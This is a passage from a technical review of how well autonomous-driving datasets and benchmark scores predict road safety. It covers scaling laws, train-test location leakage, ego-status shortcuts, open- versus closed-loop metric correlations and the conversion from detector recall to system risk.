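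Naumann, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, trained a camera-based model on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving, doubling the amount each time. They kept the mix of roads, light and speeds about the same and tested the model in separate regions. From the results up to 2,048 hours, they estimated how much data the model would need to reach the accuracy it actually reached with 8,192 hours:

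| Manoeuvre | Estimated hours needed | Actual hours |
|---|---|---|
| All driving | 4,793 | 8,192 |
| Keeping lane | 4,931 | 8,192 |
| Changing lanes | 10,000 | 8,192 |
| Turning | 2,789 | 8,192 |

A developer who relied on the estimate for turning would have planned for about a third of the data required. Naumann and colleagues estimate that reducing the overall error by another 1 percent would take about 4,000 more hours of data, and reducing it by 5 percent would take about 273,000. A larger image network reached the smaller network's best accuracy with about 3,000 hours, so a forecast for one model does not hold for another.

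All these figures compare planned paths with recordings. The researchers also let the models drive in a simulator, on two motorway routes with little traffic. The average distance before the vehicle left the road levelled off at around 1 kilometre once the training data reached 256 hours. Neither altering the training images to resemble the simulator's nor enlarging the part of the network that plans the path helped. A score based on hours of driving would have kept rising with more data, with no gain in this closed-loop test.

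In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues at Waymo (2025) trained planners on 447,000 hours of human driving and tested them in closed-loop simulation. The number of failed scenarios fell steadily as training computation grew. A scenario counted as failed if the planner caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver.

The two experiments differ in too many ways to contradict each other. Naumann's model uses camera images, which look different in a simulator, while Waymo's receives the positions of road users and the shape of the road. Waymo's result also doesn't show the effect of more data alone, because the researchers enlarged the model and the training set together. They estimate that with ten times the computation, the best model would be about 4.3 times as large and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

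*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that two kinds of planner, one that copies human drivers and one that learns by trial and error, both improved in closed-loop simulation when trained on more scenes. Three training runs at each dataset size supported the trend. The planner that copies human drivers approached a plateau after about 20,000 scenes. Bronstein and colleagues found no gain from training on all 5 million of their scenes instead of a random tenth, which is consistent with such a plateau, although the two studies used different planners and simulators.

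Scaling laws treat all hours of driving from the same mix as interchangeable. In Naumann and colleagues' data, 91.8 percent of the driving is lane keeping and 3 percent is lane changes, so 8,192 hours contain only about 250 hours of lane changes. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) calls for developers to focus more on the value of data than on its quantity. Naumann and colleagues likewise recommend collecting data for particular manoeuvres, but they did not compare a model trained on such data with one trained on the same number of ordinary hours.

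## How well results on a test dataset predict safety on the road

Researchers usually compare training sets by a model's score on test data, so the comparison is only as informative as the test. A test result is evidence of safety only if the scenes are new to the model and require the skills needed in real traffic, and if the scores agree with how the model behaves when it drives. Researchers have measured how far common tests fall short on each point, mostly with public datasets and simulators.

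### Places shared by training and test data

The best-measured case of leakage is the overlap in location between training and test images, which inflates the results of online mapping networks. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (2023) counts how many test images were taken within 5 metres of a training image. The makers of nuScenes and Argoverse 2 divided their recordings by time, which is adequate for testing detectors of moving vehicles, because the vehicles change from one drive to the next. But road layouts stay the same, so a mapping network can recognise a street from its training data and reproduce its map.

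The researchers divided both datasets again by place, with a similar mix of neighbourhoods in each part, and retrained the networks. They also tried training in some cities or districts and testing in others. The table shows the average precision, in percent, of one camera-based network, MapTRv2.

| | nuScenes | Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Test images within 5 m of a training image, original division | 85.5% | 41.9% |
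| Same measure, divided by place | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| Average precision, original division | 72.7 | 65.3 |
| Average precision, divided by place | 26.2 | 55.2 |
| Average precision, separate cities or districts | 21.4 | 45.5 |

Two further observations suggest that the networks had memorised streets. A network trained on the original nuScenes division drew road edges that were hidden from every camera. Training on four times as many frames from the same drives raised precision by up to 24.9 points on the original division, but by at most 0.7 points when the test places were new. A developer who relied on the original test would have overestimated how much the extra frames help in new places.

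The dataset with more overlap also had the larger fall, but two datasets are too few to establish a general relationship. nuScenes covers about 5 square kilometres, compared with about 17 for Argoverse 2, and has a quarter as many training images, so part of its fall may be due to a lack of variety in the training data.

The networks ranked almost the same on both splits, so the original test was still useful for choosing between them. It was less reliable for judging design choices. For example, teaching MapTRv2 to estimate depth helped noticeably on the original nuScenes split but not on the new one. A safety argument also depends on how accurate the networks are, and the original test greatly overstated their accuracy on unfamiliar streets.

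The relevant test result depends on the target operational domain. A shuttle that drives one route every day can benefit from a model that has memorized the route, at least until roadworks change the layout. A car sold across a country will keep encountering new streets, so its developer should use the results from places not in the training data.

Developers can look for leakage by comparing coordinates, if the dataset has them. Abbaspour and colleagues describe using perceptual hashes instead, which are short codes that are similar for images that look alike. Hashes can find near-copies without location data, but they may miss a junction photographed once by day and once by night. Comparing coordinates can also miss leakage, because two images taken 6 metres apart on a straight road show almost the same view but may fall outside the distance limit.

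### Test scenes that need no perception

A test can be too easy even when every location in it is new to the model. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, found that 73.9 percent of nuScenes is straight driving. They trained a small network, Ego-MLP, that receives no images, only the vehicle's speed, acceleration and yaw angle, and a driving command such as "turn left". They compared its planned paths with those of UniAD and VAD, two end-to-end camera systems whose planners were given the same kind of vehicle data for this comparison.

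| Planner | Average distance from the driver's path | Collisions with obstacles | Paths that hit a kerb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on at the current speed | 0.83 m | 1.08% | 8.62% |
| Ego-MLP, no camera | 0.35 m | 0.37% | 2.93% |
| UniAD | 0.46 m | 0.37% | 1.59% |
| VAD | 0.37 m | 0.33% | 2.47% |

A planner without camera input did about as well as the two camera systems on the usual measures, distance and collisions. It hit kerbs more often than either camera system, so Li and colleagues proposed measuring kerb hits as well.

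Besides the easy scenes, the recorded driver probably helped Ego-MLP. The speeds and accelerations it receives come from a person who could see the road. If the driver has begun to brake for a pedestrian, the network can continue the braking without any input about the pedestrian. If the network were driving the car, its inputs would not include a human driver's reactions.

The camera systems may also plan mostly from the car's own speed, making little use of the images. When Li and colleagues replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely, but its planned paths hardly got worse. When they set its input speed to 100 metres per second, the paths became absurd.

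A coverage score based on weather and road types would not reveal this weakness, because straight driving occurs in all of them. A more direct check is to count how many scenes a trivial planner can solve. *NAVSIM* (2024) presents a planning test that uses this idea to choose its scenes. As in the training-set experiments that used EPDMS, the model plans once and a simulator follows its path. The path lasts four seconds, during which the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The resulting score, PDMS, is a simpler forerunner of EPDMS:

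$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, and C for comfort. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A path that leaves the drivable area scores zero, however smooth it is. A safe, comfortable path that makes 80 percent of the possible progress scores 0.92.

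The filter removes every scene in which a planner that holds its current speed and direction scores above 80 percent. It also removes scenes in which the human driver scored below 80 percent, since a low human score often indicates a labelling error. Filtering lowered the constant-speed planner's average score from 79 to 22 percent and raised the human driver's from 91 to 95 percent.

Some of that change is automatic, because the filter removed the scenes that the constant-speed planner could solve. A fairer check is a blind network that played no part in the filtering. It scored 65.6, compared with 83.4 to 84.0 for the camera-based systems and 94.8 for the human driver. The filtered test therefore rewards perception, which the nuScenes test did not.

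The filter discards scenes in which the human scored badly, but some of these may have been difficult rather than badly labelled. The remaining scenes also no longer occur in their natural proportions, so testers who want a failure rate for the road have to reweight the results by exposure.

### From planned paths to driving

An open-loop test cannot show how errors build up. If the model steers slightly left, the next recorded image still comes from the human driver's position. When the model is driving, its steering changes where the next image is taken from, perhaps to an angle that was not in its training data.

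In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 networks to steer and tested them in the CARLA simulator, where an automated expert controlled the throttle and brake. They compared each network's average squared steering error on recordings with the share of trips it completed in an unfamiliar town. Among the better half of the results, the correlation between low error and trip completion was 0.39, so steering error explained about 15 percent of the variation in completion.

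Two of the networks had similar average errors, but one crashed on every trip while the other completed most of its trips. The network that always crashed made brief, large mistakes at turns, and these barely raised its average error over thousands of images.

Changing the test data helped more than changing the error formula. The correlation rose to 0.54 when the recordings included disturbances to the expert's steering, and to 0.77 when they included views from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right. Both kinds of data show the road as it looks from a car that has drifted off course. The best error formula reached a correlation of 0.65 with the front camera alone. The networks were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the contents of a test set affect how well its results predict driving.

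Later work confirmed the problem for planners that output a path. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 study by Dauner and colleagues that found no meaningful correlation between distance from the recorded path and closed-loop driving quality. In the 2023 nuPlan competition, the entry with the best open-loop result performed poorly in closed loop.

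#### Testing from positions beside the recorded path

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, added off-path views to real recordings. Before any model is tested, software reconstructs each scene in three dimensions and renders what the cameras would have seen from positions around the point the human driver reached after four seconds. These positions are 0.5 metres apart sideways, up to 2 metres on each side, and 5 metres apart along the road.

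The model first plans a path from the real images and gets a score $s_1$. It then plans again from each of the rendered positions and gets a score $s_2^i$ for each. The final score gives most weight to positions near the end of the model's own first path:

$$s = s_1 \sum_i \hat{w}^i s_2^i, \qquad \hat{w}^i \propto \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x^i - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $x^i$ is a rendered position, $\hat{x}$ is the end of the first path, and $\sigma^2$ is 0.1 by default. Suppose distances are in metres and the first path ends exactly at one rendered position. The model scores 0.9 from that position and 0.4 from each of the positions half a metre to either side. Each side position has 29 percent of the central one's weight, so the average is 0.72. If the first path scored 0.95, the final score is 0.68, whereas a test without the rendered views would have reported 0.95.

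Cao and colleagues tested 83 planners from 244 real starting points and 4,164 rendered ones, and compared the results with the planners' closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator. The correlation was 0.89, compared with 0.83 when the test used only the real starting points. The distance between a planner's path and the human driver's path had almost no correlation with the closed-loop score.

For several reasons, the correlation is higher than a developer should expect in practice. The planners ranged from simple constant-speed rules to advanced systems, and almost any sensible test can separate planners that differ so much. The scoring formulas are also closely related, since *NAVSIM* describes PDMS as an efficient version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. Cao and colleagues chose how to combine the two stages after comparing correlations for several options. The planners also received perfect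 information about the road and other vehicles, so the experiment did not test whether the rendered images predict perception failures.

#### A harder simulator test

*Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) repeated Codevilla's 2018 comparison on 36 longer routes in CARLA. It measured driving by the Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for collisions and traffic violations. Two error formulas whose correlations with driving performance were 0.65 and 0.64 in Codevilla's study had correlations of only 0.22 and 0.56 in this one. NAVSIM's score also had a weaker correlation than it had on nuPlan.

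The paper's own measure gives more weight to errors in scenes where the model is uncertain. It estimates uncertainty by running the network several times with random parts switched off and checking how much the outputs vary. The measure's correlation with the Driving Score was 0.69, and rose to 0.80 when uncertainty was estimated by comparing several separately trained networks instead.

The 82 models in this study were variants of one design, and the researchers weakened some of them by switching off up to 30 percent of their units during the test, so the results may not hold for systems from different companies. The measure also combines several errors using optimised weights. If the researchers optimised those weights on the same 82 models, that could make the correlation too high.

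Aich and colleagues also tested networks on small vehicles, including a radio-controlled car on a pedestrian plaza. Their measure had the highest correlations on short, staged scenarios, but unweighted error predicted the Driving Score better on the longer routes.

#### Eight planners on two tests

In a 2026 comparison, Wang and colleagues used published results for eight end-to-end planners on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. The 2026 survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* classifies the original NAVSIM test as open-loop and Bench2Drive as fully closed-loop. Bench2Drive has 220 short CARLA routes with 44 kinds of interactive scenarios.

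| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM: avoiding collisions | NAVSIM: progress | Bench2Drive: Driving Score | Bench2Drive: routes without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 97.8 | 78.8 | 45.8 | 16% |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 98.3 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 30% |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 98.5 | 81.9 | 61.7 | 31% |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 98.1 | 81.8 | 73.9 | 50% |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 98.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 | 50% |
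| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 99.5 | 84.3 | 66.8 | 42% |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 98.5 | 88.6 | 89.2 | 70% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 98.6 | 91.3 | 83.0 | 60% |

The rank correlation between the NAVSIM score and the Driving Score is 0.90. With only eight planners, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 0.5 to 0.98. A separate comparison of seven planners found no significant correlation between distance from the human path and the Driving Score. (The paper gives −0.36, but its own table yields −0.14.)

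The collision score is the most relevant to safety, but its rank correlation with the Driving Score is only 0.45, compared with 0.83 for progress. Wang and colleagues attribute the weak collision result partly to a ceiling effect, since all eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5. The sample is also too small to show that progress is the better predictor, because the interval for the collision correlation runs from about −0.4 to 0.9.

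SafeDrive ranks first at avoiding collisions on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues suggest that it drives cautiously and loses points for being too slow. However, they also say that the version of Bench2Drive used for these figures reports slow driving separately and does not deduct points for it from the Driving Score. Timeouts could still explain the result, but confirming this would require a count of SafeDrive's violations.

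The Driving Score is an imperfect measure of safety because it also rewards finishing the route. A cautious planner that stops partway can score worse than one that finishes after a minor collision. A test that predicts the Driving Score well may therefore predict collisions less well, and readers cannot tell from the eight published scores whether it does.

The table also shows that a high open-loop score guarantees little about closed-loop performance. SparseDriveV2 scores 98.5 for avoiding collisions on NAVSIM, yet it fails to finish or commits a violation on 30 percent of the Bench2Drive routes. Those routes are deliberately difficult, and errors can accumulate on each for much longer than NAVSIM's four seconds.

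Open-loop tests may be more useful for comparing versions of the same model. According to Wang and colleagues, Waymo's scaling study found a regular relationship between open-loop error and closed-loop failures within one family of models, but the relationship does not hold across different designs. A developer could therefore use this relationship to track its own progress, but an authority could not use it to compare two manufacturers.

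### Whether varied tests find more faults

A varied test set can be valuable even if its average score predicts little about safety on the road, because one serious failure is enough to reveal a fault. One way to add variety is to render views from beside the recorded path. Cao and colleagues report that this exposed failures that standard closed-loop simulation might not reach, and that average scores were usually lower as a result. Because some of those failures would rarely happen on the road, the method gives little weight to positions far from the model's own path.

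The evidence for variety in the listed conditions is weaker. In the planted-fault simulation experiments described earlier, tests that covered more situations found slightly more faults in one study and no more than random tests in another.

Some testers measure a test dataset's variety by neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test input activates. The measure is modeled on code coverage, the share of a program's lines that a test executes. The analogy is loose because executing a faulty line often produces a wrong result, whereas a network has no single faulty line, and the same units can take part in both right and wrong answers.

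A varied set of images could activate every unit in VAD's perception module, giving full neuron coverage there, without revealing that the planner relies mainly on the vehicle's speed. Replacing the images, for example with blank ones, or changing the speed reveals that fault directly. To show that neuron coverage is useful for driving, researchers would have to compare it with the number of distinct faults found by test sets of equal size, since larger sets tend to raise both coverage and the number of faults found.

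### From detector accuracy to system risk

Many driving datasets test detectors rather than planners, and a detector's miss rate differs from the vehicle's accident rate. The detector has many chances to detect most objects as the vehicle approaches them, and other parts of the system can correct its mistakes or make them worse.

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through the conversion for an aircraft. A camera on a taxiing aircraft looks for "No Entry" signs, and the system warns the crew when it confirms one. Confirmation requires detections in at least 6 of 12 images, so the system misses a sign if the detector fails in 7 or more. If the detector misses the sign in each image with probability $p$, independently of the other images, the probability of missing it altogether is

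$$P(\text{sign missed}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{\,i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

The safety target is at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 taxi operations. For a detector that misses one image in ten ($p = 0.1$), the formula gives about 0.5 in 10,000, so the detector appears to meet the target easily.

That conclusion depends on independence, which Pai acknowledges does not hold for successive video images. If dirt or glare hides a sign in one image, it will probably hide it in the next. The following illustration keeps the miss rate per image at 10 percent and changes only how the misses are distributed:

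| Distribution of the misses | Images missed | Signs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in every image | 10% | 0.005% |
| 1% of signs never detected, other misses independent | 10% | 1% |
| 10% of signs never detected, the rest always detected | 10% | 10% |

The detector's recall is 90 percent in all three cases, but the share of signs it misses varies by a factor of 2,000. In the middle case, the system misses 50 times as many signs as the target allows. A test set of separate images cannot distinguish these cases, so testers need recordings of whole approaches to many different signs.

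Pai defends the independent model as a way to set requirements and says that engineers must verify the finished system with realistic, dependent data. All three detectors in the illustration meet the requirement for single images, so that verification has to test the system's target as well. By the rule of three, showing with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is at most 2 in 10,000 takes about 15,000 independent approaches without a miss.

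The acceptable miss rate also depends on what else could prevent an accident. In Pai's example, the pilots are the main safeguard and the alert is a backup, so the target is fairly lenient. If pilots notice 99 of every 100 signs that the system misses, only 1 miss in 100 leads to an aircraft entering a prohibited area. A driverless car has no driver to notice what the detector misses, so the same detector would create a much higher risk unless another sensor or a map supplied the information.

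The calculation leaves out false alarms. Requiring fewer detections to confirm a sign makes the system miss fewer signs, but it also makes it easier for a few false detections to trigger a warning. A false detection can make a car brake suddenly in front of following traffic. The timing of a miss also matters. A detector that finds a pedestrian in the last 6 of 12 images has the same recall as one that finds the pedestrian in the first 6, but it leaves less room to brake.

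A developer cannot assume that a more accurate detector makes a vehicle safer. When VAD's detector failed completely, the planned paths barely changed, so a modest improvement in detection would probably change them very little.

### Comparison with crashes on the road

The correlations above use outcomes from simulators and small robotic vehicles, not crashes on public roads. The studies of coverage, representativeness, rarity and label quality described earlier do not compare their scores with crash rates either, so none of this work measures how well a dataset score predicts safety on the road.

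Tests on a proving ground are closer to road driving than simulation is. The *OVPD* dataset records full-size vehicles reacting to simulated traffic on a closed site. Each of 20 teams drove one run of about ten minutes through 15 scenarios. These runs include real steering, braking and delays, which simulators reproduce imperfectly, but with only one run per team, chance can strongly affect the results.

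The OnSite competition also held an online round before the vehicle tests. Researchers could compare each team's online and proving-ground results to check whether simulated tests predict how a real vehicle behaves. However, only the teams that did well online advanced to the vehicle tests, and their similar online scores would make any correlation harder to see.

Waymo has the driving data needed to compare test results with safety on the road. Its service had fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 127 million miles. That record reflects the whole service, including the sensors, software, choice of streets and remote support, so it cannot show how much the quality of any dataset contributed.

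To isolate that contribution, a company would have to road-test models trained or selected with different datasets and count their crashes. Suppose one model has one injury crash per million miles and another has 20 percent fewer. Each would need to drive about 350 million miles to give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is nearly three times the distance in Waymo's comparison, and it would compare only two datasets.

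The company could get an answer sooner by counting near-crashes. If they were 100 times as common as injury crashes, 3.5 million miles per version would be enough to detect the same relative difference. The company would have to show that versions with fewer near-crashes also have fewer crashes. It would also have to assign the versions to vehicles at random, because a version that drove on quieter streets would look safer whatever data its developers had used.
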